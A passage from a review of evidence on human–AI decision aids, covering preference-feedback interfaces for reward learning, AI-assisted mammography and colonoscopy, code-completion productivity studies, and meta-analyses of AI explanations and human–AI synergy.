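1. The program records each movement as a series of joint angles and positions. It measures how similar two movements are after stretching or compressing them in time, so that a slow hop can match a fast one.
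2. It repeatedly merges the most similar movements into larger groups, which produces a tree. In ten test cases, movements in these groups had more similar true rewards than movements in groups found on two common kinds of scatterplot.
3. It draws the tree as a ring, with coloured lines for comparisons the user has already made as well as the grey lines for suggestions.
4. The user picks two groups, watches their videos side by side, removes any that don't belong and chooses the better group.
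5. The program turns this choice into preferences between pairs of movements. Groups of six and four give six pairs, enough to include every movement at least once. The researchers had tried using all 24 possible pairs, but the robots often got stuck with poor behaviour.

To make a suggestion, the program looks for two groups on which its three reward models disagree when comparing across the groups, but agree when comparing within each group. It also prefers groups of similar size:

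suggestion score = disagreement between groups / (size ratio × disagreement within groups)

For example, if disagreement is 0.8 between the groups and 0.2 within them, two groups of equal size score 4. If one group is twice as large as the other, the score falls to 2. (The actual formula also adds a tiny number to the bottom of the fraction to avoid dividing by zero.)

### What happened when experts used it

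Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that the robots undergo, taught a one-legged robot to move to the right. Each person used both this tool and an ordinary one that showed two videos at a time, giving 21 minutes of feedback with each. The researchers varied the order of the tools. Because everyone used both, differences in skill between people cannot explain the results.

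| | Two videos at a time | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences collected | baseline | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

Participants rated the new tool as more efficient and more useful but harder to use. The person who trained the best robot with it still found the ordinary tool less mentally demanding. The new tool also produced the better robot in seven of ten sessions, but there were too few participants to show a statistically significant difference in reward.

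The new tool produced 86.7% more preferences for training in the same time, but people did not necessarily make more judgments, because one decision about two groups can count as six preferences. For every 100 preferences from the ordinary tool, of which about 13 were errors, the new tool produced about 187, of which 20 were errors.

A preference can also contradict the true reward without being a mistake. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a test in which, for some comparisons, most labellers preferred the movement with the lower reward, because a movement can score well and still look clumsy. Kompatscher and colleagues told participants to judge the robot first by its movement to the right and then, if there was a tie, by its height, so this is less of a problem in their study.

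The experiment cannot show which part of the tool helped, because the new version added the ring, group comparisons and a record of past choices, and also let people pick their own comparisons. Participants found about a third of the comparisons themselves, but the researchers had told them to follow the suggestions two-thirds of the time. The split therefore largely reflects the instructions and is weak evidence of how useful people found the suggestions.

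### Separating suggestions from the user's own choices

Kompatscher and colleagues also ran a simulation that separates some of these features. Three kinds of simulated user gave feedback on six tasks, with five training runs per task. One compared pairs that the system picked, another compared groups that the system picked, and the third picked its own groups. The researchers put rewards across tasks on a common scale, where 0 and 1 mark the lower and upper quartiles of the results.

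| | Pairs picked by system | Groups picked by system | Groups picked by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of preferences | 400 | 1,209 | 690 |
| Reward compared with pairs | baseline | 0.41 higher | 0.69 higher |
| Reward with equal numbers of preferences | 0.582 | −0.003 | 0.920 |

The middle row comes from the main simulation, in which only the advantage of user-picked groups over pairs was significant. Kompatscher and colleagues report this advantage as a 69.34% improvement, but it seems to be a difference on the common scale. They report that system-picked groups beat pairs by 41.3% and that user-picked groups beat system-picked groups by 28.04%. These two figures add up to exactly 69.34%, as differences on one scale would. If they were relative increases, the gap between the two kinds of group would be about 20%.

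In a second simulation, all three users had the same number of preferences, and system-picked groups did significantly worse than pairs. Their apparent advantage in the main simulation therefore probably came from collecting three times as many preferences. Preferences derived from a single group decision overlap, so each one adds less information than a separate judgment would.

*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes a similar problem that OpenAI faced when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. Treating these closely related pairs separately encouraged overfitting, so the developers kept all the pairs from one prompt together during training.

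When every method had the same number of preferences, user-picked groups did best. They were clearly better than system-picked groups, though their lead over pairs could be due to chance (p = 0.078). But the simulated user had an unfair advantage over a real person, who has to watch the videos to find out which movements are good. It had access to the true reward of every movement and used this to spread its comparisons evenly from bad to good.

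The simulated user also never looked at a ring, so although the simulation suggests that well-spread comparisons are valuable, it cannot show whether the ring helps people find them. Testing this would require an experiment in which some people choose groups with the ring and others choose from a plain list.

### Are suggested comparisons better than random ones?

Other researchers have compared suggestions directly with random choice and found inconsistent benefits. In *B-Pref* (2021), which used simulated teachers, picking pairs the model was uncertain about worked better than picking at random. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) reports a similar advantage with 100 labels from crowd workers.

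Real people's labels have also produced less favourable results. For *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each labelled 100 pairs of routes through a maze. When the researchers trained a model on 15 pairs from one person, random pairs did slightly better than pairs picked by disagreement between models. Random pairs did slightly worse when the researchers pooled all 600 labels, because a larger pool has more good pairs to pick from.

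*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used simulated labels in its main experiments, and selected pairs did much worse than random ones on two of 12 tasks. The researchers also ran a separate test with labels from crowd workers, which they suspect reflected several conflicting preferences. If so, a rule that seeks out uncertainty might keep choosing pairs on which people disagree, and more labels would not resolve the disagreement.

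How much behaviour each comparison shows may matter more than which behaviour it shows. In *LEMUR* (2026), picking the most uncertain pairs was only modestly better than picking pairs at random, while showing more behaviour in each comparison had a larger effect. This may be a reason to compare groups, although those experiments used longer clips rather than groups.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that chose prompts on which a language model was uncertain, then pairs of answers with a large predicted difference in quality. It found little or no advantage over random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. The method did help one small model, Gemma-2B, avoid occasional severe losses of general ability. The study used AI judges in place of people and tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the result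 may not hold for larger models or human raters.

### Breaking long answers into claims

People who compare language models' answers have to read two long texts and remember how they differ. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that gives raters an overview of both. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information. Another model estimates how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the interface shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. Lines labelled with keywords connect similar claims in the two answers. The shading and lines suggest where to look, but the interface does not recommend an answer, and raters can still read the full texts.

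The researchers asked 160 people to choose the more helpful answer in ten conversations, five with this interface and five with the texts alone. They counted a choice as correct if it matched the one in a set of human preferences that Anthropic had collected.

| | Texts alone | With claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Average time per choice | baseline | 18 seconds longer |

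The gain in accuracy was statistically significant. The reference choices came from people who had not used the new interface, so its models could not have influenced them. This avoids the problem described in the previous section, where suggested labels inflated models' scores. But agreeing with earlier raters does not make a choice right, especially when the question is which answer someone prefers. The researchers also acknowledge that the way the language model presents the claims could bias raters.

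Accuracy rose by 6.4 points among the 138 people who did not report complete certainty. This fits a simulation in which splitting answers into claims helped most clearly when raters' choices were noisy. The subgroup result is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because people rated their certainty after seeing the interface, which could have affected how certain they felt.

Many raters liked the interface for complex questions, but some found it distracting for simple ones. One participant warned that people might analyse the claims without getting an overall impression of the text. Shi and colleagues accept that the method does not suit judgments of tone, style or coherence.

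They also ran a smaller study to find out which features mattered. The 36 participants used the full interface, a version without lines and a version without shading, for three comparisons each.

| | Correct choices | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full interface | 66.7% | 4.31 |
| Without lines | 65.7% | 3.94 |
| Without shading | 63.0% | 3.81 |

Usefulness ratings differed significantly between the versions, but the evidence on accuracy is very weak. Out of 108 judgments per version, the full interface led to only one more correct choice than the version without lines and four more than the version without shading. All three versions split the answers into claims, so the study cannot show how much the splitting contributed.

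### Why the credit is hard to divide

These tools are difficult to evaluate partly because each changes several parts of the interface at once. In an overview, Shi, who co-authored the work on both the ring and the claims interface, divides feedback interfaces into five stages: which outputs people see, how the interface transforms them, how it displays them, what users can do with them, and what form the feedback takes. Compared with showing two videos at a time, the ring changes every stage except which outputs people see. The claims interface changes three stages but still asks people to choose between two answers.

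According to the overview, the ring also reduces mental effort by showing past comparisons. But in the original experiment, several participants commented that the tool was more demanding. The record of past comparisons might have saved some effort while other features added more, but nobody tested the record separately.

If features work better together, testing them separately can still leave it unclear how much each one contributes. In a hypothetical example, researchers test four versions of a tool and count the correct preferences that people give in a session.

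| | No overview | Overview |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 100 | 130 |
| Suggestions | 110 | 160 |

A study that compares only the plain and complete versions finds a gain of 60. Adding only the overview to the plain version gives a gain of 30, and adding only the suggestions gives 10, which together fall 20 short of the full gain. Removing the overview from the complete version lowers the result by 50, and removing the suggestions lowers it by 30, which together exceed the full gain. The extra 20 comes from combining the two features, perhaps because the overview helps people see which suggestions are worth following.

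Only a study that tests all four versions can show this. Such studies are hard to run with experts because they take so much of each participant's time. In the robot experiment, each participant spent about two hours testing just two versions.

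## Evidence from everyday use

Radiologists and programmers may use an AI aid every working day for years, whereas even two hours with a tool is a lot to ask of an expert in an experiment. In their daily work, they get used to the aid's false alarms, and their mistakes have real consequences. Researchers can observe this by studying routine use, but they usually have less control over who uses the aid and on which cases.

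### Marks on mammograms

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection for mammography. The software marks suspicious spots on a breast X-ray, and the radiologist decides whether they need follow-up. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, raised its payments for using the software in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms.

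Early results were poor. At seven US facilities that introduced the marks between 1998 and 2002, biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, while the rate of cancers found hardly changed (from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000). But radiologists were still learning to use the marks, and they were working with film instead of digital images.

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) addressed both problems by using records of 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. They linked the records to cancer registries to see which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist flagged, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist cleared.

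| | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 271 radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity, all 271 radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity, 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Only the difference among the 107 radiologists was significant. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the marks did not change the results, so inexperience with them does not explain the lack of benefit.

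The lower sensitivity among the 107 radiologists is worrying but uncertain. Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without marks rules out differences in skill between radiologists, but nobody assigned the marks at random, and some radiologists may have used them more on difficult images. They also read most of their mammograms with marks (a median of 93%), which left few unmarked ones for comparison.

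The marks had looked promising in early laboratory studies, which, according to Lehman and colleagues, tested whether the program could mark cancers on selected mammograms. In screening, almost none of the women have cancer. Even on the most optimistic estimate, the program would reveal one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, so a radiologist would have to dismiss thousands of similar marks and still act on the useful one.

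### A trial that changed who reads which image

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a much newer program and got better results. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI group worked:

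1. The program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists saw the score. If it was 8 or higher, they first read the images without marks and then looked at them again with marks on suspicious areas.
4. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, radiologists had instructions to call the woman back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

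Among the first 80,033 women, this procedure cut readings by 44%, from 83,231 to 46,345. The main question was whether it would also miss more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening.

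| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in sensitivity was significant, but the difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The confidence interval for that difference runs from 35% fewer cancers with AI to 18% more, which just meets the trial's requirement to rule out an increase of more than 20%.

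Sensitivity can rise because screening finds more cancers or because there are fewer interval cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the full trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If AI had raised detection to 6.4 but left interval cancers at 1.76, sensitivity would have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Finding these early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

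MASAI strongly supports the whole procedure but provides only weak evidence for the marks. Only about 30% of examinations were eligible for marks, and the AI group also differed in the number of readers, the visible risk scores and the instructions for the highest-risk cases. Having a second radiologist read the riskiest images might have produced much of the benefit without any marks. To find out, researchers would need a third group with the same scores and reading rules but no marks.

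### Colonoscopy after the aid is switched off

A person who works with an AI aid for months may also start to work differently without it. Researchers can test this in colonoscopy, where a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and software marks possible growths on the screen as they appear. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

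*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the software was automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared roughly three months before the software was introduced with three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre.

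| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the marks become less focused and less motivated when they have to search without them.

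The detection rate with the software on complicates this explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points on average, so if the doctors had only become worse at working alone, their rate with AI should have been higher than the original 28.4%. It was lower, although that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the doctors searched less carefully even with the software on, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

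The earlier and later patients may well have differed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. If AI had no effect and 795 of the 1,382 later patients were just like the earlier ones, the other 587 would need a detection rate of about 18% to produce the results. That is plausible, since the rate among patients under 60 was 14.8%. But the results were adjusted for age and sex, so the patients would have to differ in some other way, such as their reason for referral. The researchers did not know that reason for 37% of the patients examined without AI. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent searching, so they could not check whether the busier schedule had led to hastier examinations.

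Two other studies found little sign of lost skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of detection software. The seven inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. Adjusted for differences between patients and examinations, the final rate was about the same as the first. The software helped these doctors while it was on, but there is no clear evidence that they learned from it or came to depend on it.

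*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 doctors. Those who already had high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. This is evidence against a large loss of skill, but doctors may improve over three years anyway. Only a comparison with doctors who never used AI could show whether those in the study would have improved more without it.

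Possible loss of skill also matters for trials of the software's benefits, because AI will look better than it is if doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working alone. At the Polish centres, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% in the later period, but both rates were below the original rate.

### What logs of code suggestions measure

Software companies can observe everyday use on a much larger scale. A code completion tool, which is like autocomplete for lines of code, can record every suggestion it shows and whether the programmer accepts it. The acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that programmers accept.

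Ziegler and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, matched the usage logs of 2,047 programmers who used GitHub Copilot in their normal work with their survey answers about how productive they felt with it. The acceptance rate was more closely related to felt productivity than any other measure they tested, including measures of whether accepted code was still there, unchanged or nearly so, some time later.

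The correlation between accepting suggestions and feeling productive was weak, at about 0.24. Good suggestions may lead people to accept more of them and feel more productive, but people who like the tool may also accept suggestions more readily and give it better ratings. The researchers worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot. They measured how productive people felt, not how much working software they produced.

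An invented example shows what an acceptance rate leaves out.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 100 |
| Accepted | 30 | 20 |
| Accepted, then deleted or largely rewritten | 18 | 3 |
| Accepted and kept | 12 | 17 |

Tool A has the higher acceptance rate, but programmers keep more of tool B's code. Even the number of kept suggestions doesn't show whether the code is correct, or whether the programmer would have typed the same thing just as quickly. It also leaves out the time spent reading rejected suggestions. A company could raise tool B's acceptance rate by hiding suggestions that programmers are unlikely to accept, without improving the others.

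Logs can record later edits, as the work on Copilot shows, but edits are hard to interpret. A programmer may accept a flawed suggestion because it is a useful starting point, or leave one unedited because nobody has noticed the flaw.

### When programmers misjudge their own speed

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested whether AI saves developers time. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well. To compare work with and without AI, METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use it.

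Most developers used Cursor, an editor that suggested code and also let them discuss the project with a language model and have it change several files at once. The trial therefore tested AI assistance as a whole, and its results don't apply directly to a tool that only completes lines of code.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

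The developers accepted less than 44% of the AI-generated code, and they often had to clean up what they accepted. They also knew their projects well enough to work quickly without AI. People new to a project might have gained more. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models.

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were compatible with no change. METR considered these estimates unreliable because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those are probably the tasks on which AI saves the most time, so the true benefit may be larger. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but the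 trial could not show by how much.

The slowdown in the first trial is therefore a poor guide to current tools. But the developers' misjudgment still weakens the case for using acceptance rates to measure productivity. Ziegler and colleagues showed that acceptance rates are related to how productive people feel, and METR showed that people can feel faster while working more slowly. Copilot's users may have saved time, but neither their survey answers nor their acceptance rates can show that they did.

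### What each design can miss

A before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of the aid from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. The Polish researchers could have reduced this problem by also following centres that did not introduce the software. The suspension of screening would have affected those centres too, so a larger drop at the centres with AI would have been better evidence of lost skill.

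Random assignment removes most such differences, but a trial in routine service can still have a distorted comparison group. In MASAI, radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with or without AI, so the same people read for both groups and neither group got the better radiologists. But if working with AI made them less careful without it, standard screening would look worse than it was before the trial. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

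METR's second trial shows another weakness. People who have come to depend on a tool may refuse to work without it, at least on some tasks. Logs avoid this problem because nobody has to give up the tool. But logs contain no comparison with working unaided, so even millions of recorded suggestions cannot show how much time a tool saves.

### Where field and laboratory results agree

Results from everyday use support the laboratory finding that people judge an aid's benefits poorly, and they fit evidence that a missing mark can mislead people. In a laboratory test described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten British radiologists found a median of 71% of certain cancers on their own, but only 39% when they used an AI that failed to mark them. This effect could explain why some US radiologists found fewer cancers with an aid's marks than without them.

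Findings conflict most clearly on the size of the benefit. Mammogram marks looked more useful in early laboratory tests than they were in practice. For colonoscopy, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that studies of routine practice have sometimes found smaller gains than conventional trials, though a large trial in ordinary clinics found that the gain persisted. The software also leads doctors to remove 11% to 39% more harmless polyps, and no randomised trial has yet shown that it prevents cancer.

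MASAI seems to conflict with laboratory findings in the other direction, since radiologists in simulated reading sessions made many more mistakes when the AI was wrong. Both results can be true, because AI errors were much more common in those sessions than they are likely to be in a screening programme.

*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that AI helps in mammography and colonoscopy because doctors can quickly inspect the place it marks. This resembles Fok and Weld's argument about answers that people can check. But radiologists could inspect the old mammogram marks just as quickly, and those did not help. Deciding whether a marked spot is cancer still takes judgment, and thousands of false marks make it harder to judge each one carefully.

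## Pooled results and the role of outcome feedback

Studies of the same kind of aid often produce conflicting results, and many are too small to detect a modest effect. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Several have found that people do better with AI advice than without it, and the most direct comparisons suggest that explanations add little to that gain. Some researchers think explanations would help more if people found out afterwards which answers were right.

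### How a meta-analysis combines studies

Studies measure performance on different scales, so researchers convert each result to a standardised mean difference before pooling the results. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If people with explanations average 74%, people without them average 72% and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the standardised mean difference is (74 − 72) / 10 = 0.2. Researchers usually report a version called Hedges' g, which corrects a slight overestimate in small samples.

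They then average the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Here is an invented example with three studies:

| | People | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Study A | 400 | 0.05 |
| Study B | 100 | 0.20 |
| Study C | 40 | 0.60 |

A simple average would be 0.28. Weighting the studies by their precision, which here is roughly proportional to the number of people, gives 0.12, but this assumes that the aid has the same true effect in every study. A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary with the task, the people and the design, and gives small studies more weight. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate would be 0.20.

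The studies in this field differ so much that researchers generally pool them with random-effects models. The pooled figure is an average of many different effects, so a particular aid may do much better or worse. Researchers describe this variation with I², the share of the variation between results beyond what chance would produce, and a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new study would probably lie.

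### Why benefits, null effects and costs add up to more than 100%

Müller counted results instead of pooling them. Of the 68 studies of saliency maps, 47 had a baseline without explanations. Of these 47, 26 (55.3%) found some benefit, 33 (70.2%) some null effect and 14 (29.8%) some cost. The counts add up to more than 47 because one study can report several kinds of result. For example, a study counts in all three groups if a heatmap raises accuracy when the AI is right, lowers it when the AI is wrong and leaves the time per image unchanged.

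The counts show that mixed results are common, but not how large the effects are, because a study with a large overall benefit counts the same as one with a small benefit in a single condition. Some of the null effects may come from studies too small to detect an effect. Only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

Müller found the most consistent benefits when people had to find faults in a model. In two studies, people with heatmaps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale and more likely to recommend a sound one, although they did not reject the biased model completely. One of the two also found that heatmaps helped people judge models that had learned a misleading cue, but not models trained on wrongly labelled images.

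Benefits were rarer when people had to judge the image. Two studies reported that heatmaps helped people classify everyday objects, but both compared people's performance with chance. One of them also replaced the class names with labels such as "class 1", so people could tell the options apart only by their heatmaps. Heatmaps usually did not help doctors classify medical images.

The AI's accuracy also had opposite effects in the two kinds of task. Heatmaps helped people judge the model mostly when the AI was wrong, because they could show that it had relied on the wrong part of the image. In tasks where people had to judge the image itself, heatmaps helped only when the AI was right, because they then pointed to useful evidence. Heatmaps in these tasks were therefore least useful when people most needed to overrule the AI.

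### Explained advice compared with the bare answer

Haag pooled 33 studies in which separate groups of people classified cases with different kinds of support. People with explained AI advice scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no support (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). Their advantage over people who saw the AI's advice without an explanation, which measures what the explanations add, was only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16). If individual scores on a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the first difference would be about 5 points and the second less than 1.

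Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design, conduct or reporting had distorted the result. Common problems were missing details about how researchers had assigned people to groups, and the removal of participants after assignment. The estimated benefit over the bare answer was higher in the weaker studies:

| Risk of bias | Studies with this rating | Benefit over the AI's answer alone |
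|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 |
| High | 4 | 0.28 |

The interval for the low-risk studies runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so their result is compatible with no benefit or a small one, but a large average benefit is unlikely. The weaker studies did not report larger benefits in the comparison with no support, which suggests that the large gain from AI advice as a whole does not depend on them.

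Explanations that marked or ranked the important features had an estimated benefit of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. The last two estimates were imprecise, and the differences between the three types could be due to chance.

An earlier analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reached similar figures from fewer studies, covering nine articles. It estimated the benefit of explained advice at 0.59 over no support and 0.07 over the AI's answer alone. The second figure could be due to chance, since its interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30. Haag's larger collection gave a narrower interval but included some of the same articles, so the two results do not independently confirm each other.

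Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval for the benefit over the bare answer. It ran from −0.59 to 0.74, so a new explanation could plausibly do substantial harm or good. In Haag's data, most of the variation came from five unusual results. Removing them lowered I² from 50% to 15% and left the average almost unchanged at 0.10. Most explanations tested on classification tasks probably had a small effect on accuracy.

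These averages cover only accuracy, which can rise simply because people follow a good AI more often. Haag also left out studies in which people predicted the model's answers, a task for which Müller found heatmaps more useful. A small average benefit for decisions is not a reason to withhold heatmaps from developers who are looking for faults.

### Acceptance without accuracy

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve users' accuracy or reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations even when better information is available. Very technical explanations and very simple ones could both strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who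 knew little about AI.

Romeo and Conti did not calculate a pooled effect, and they included only studies of automation bias or over-reliance. Researchers who expect over-reliance are likely to design experiments in which it can occur, so the review is a poor guide to how common the problem is. Its findings do agree with Haag's, although Haag selected studies differently.

Romeo and Conti see more promise in getting people to check the AI's recommendations, and suggest explanations that prompt them to do so, because greater effort at verification was associated with less acceptance of wrong recommendations. Buçinca and colleagues tested designs with a similar purpose, which forced people to pause or give their own answer first, but these also made people reject more good advice.

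### Compared with the better of the two

People working with AI can do better than they would alone and still do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations, so on average there was no human-AI synergy.

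The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments from the analysis used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time:

| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
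| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little basis for overruling a system that is right almost three times in four. This explanation fits the evidence that experts resist wrong advice to the extent that they can judge the case better than the AI, but the analysis did not test the explanation directly.

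Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected synergy or the gain over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to give these aids less attention and instead study how to divide the work between people and AI. That advice goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the analysis compared experiments that had explanations with others that did not, and these also differed in their tasks, people and AI systems. Haag's comparison is better suited to the question because it uses groups within the same experiment, and it also showed little benefit.

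The same three researchers have since automated the whole procedure. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and to extract the results. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The main figures from all the analyses are close to one another:

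| | Comparison | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Explained advice and no support | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Haag, 2026 | Explained advice and no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI and people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with AI and people alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
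| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Explained advice and bare answer | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag, 2026 | Explained advice and bare answer | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI and the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with AI and the better of the two | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The analyses therefore seem to disagree mostly because they make different comparisons. People given AI advice with explanations can decide much better than people given no advice, hardly better than people given only the AI's answer, and worse than the AI alone.

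The 2026 analysis contains one result in favour of explanations. Gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI explained itself than in those where it did not (p = 0.002). The researchers report no such link with synergy. They describe the finding as exploratory, because they tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Cohen and colleagues' results on law school questions suggest that explanations from language models could be more useful than the heatmaps and bar charts of earlier studies. To test this, researchers would need to pool experiments that compare a generative AI's answer with and without its explanation.

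### The argument for feedback

In most of these experiments, people never learned whether an answer was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that this makes AI support look worse than it needs to be. They checked the experiments in the 74 papers of the 2024 analysis and found that only ten gave outcome feedback in any condition. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

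Feedback is likely to matter especially when the AI's answers come with explanations. Suppose a heatmap sometimes highlights the branch instead of the bird. A user who never sees the right answers has to guess whether this means the AI is more likely to be wrong. With feedback, the user can notice that the AI is often wrong when the heatmap highlights the branch, and start to overrule it. Without an explanation, feedback can still show how often the AI is right, but it gives the user fewer clues about which answers to doubt.

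Berger and colleagues found a pattern that fits this idea. The table gives their estimates of synergy.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Experiments with explanations | −0.31 | 0.30 |

When people received explanations but no feedback, the estimate is clearly negative (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they received both, the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the data do not establish that these human–AI pairs achieve synergy. The difference between the two estimates is 0.60, but its interval runs from 0 to 0.94. In experiments without explanations, there was no sign that feedback made a difference.

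The positive estimate rests on 24 results from at most ten papers, while the negative one rests on 148 results. With so few papers behind the positive estimate, one research group's choice of task could strongly influence it.

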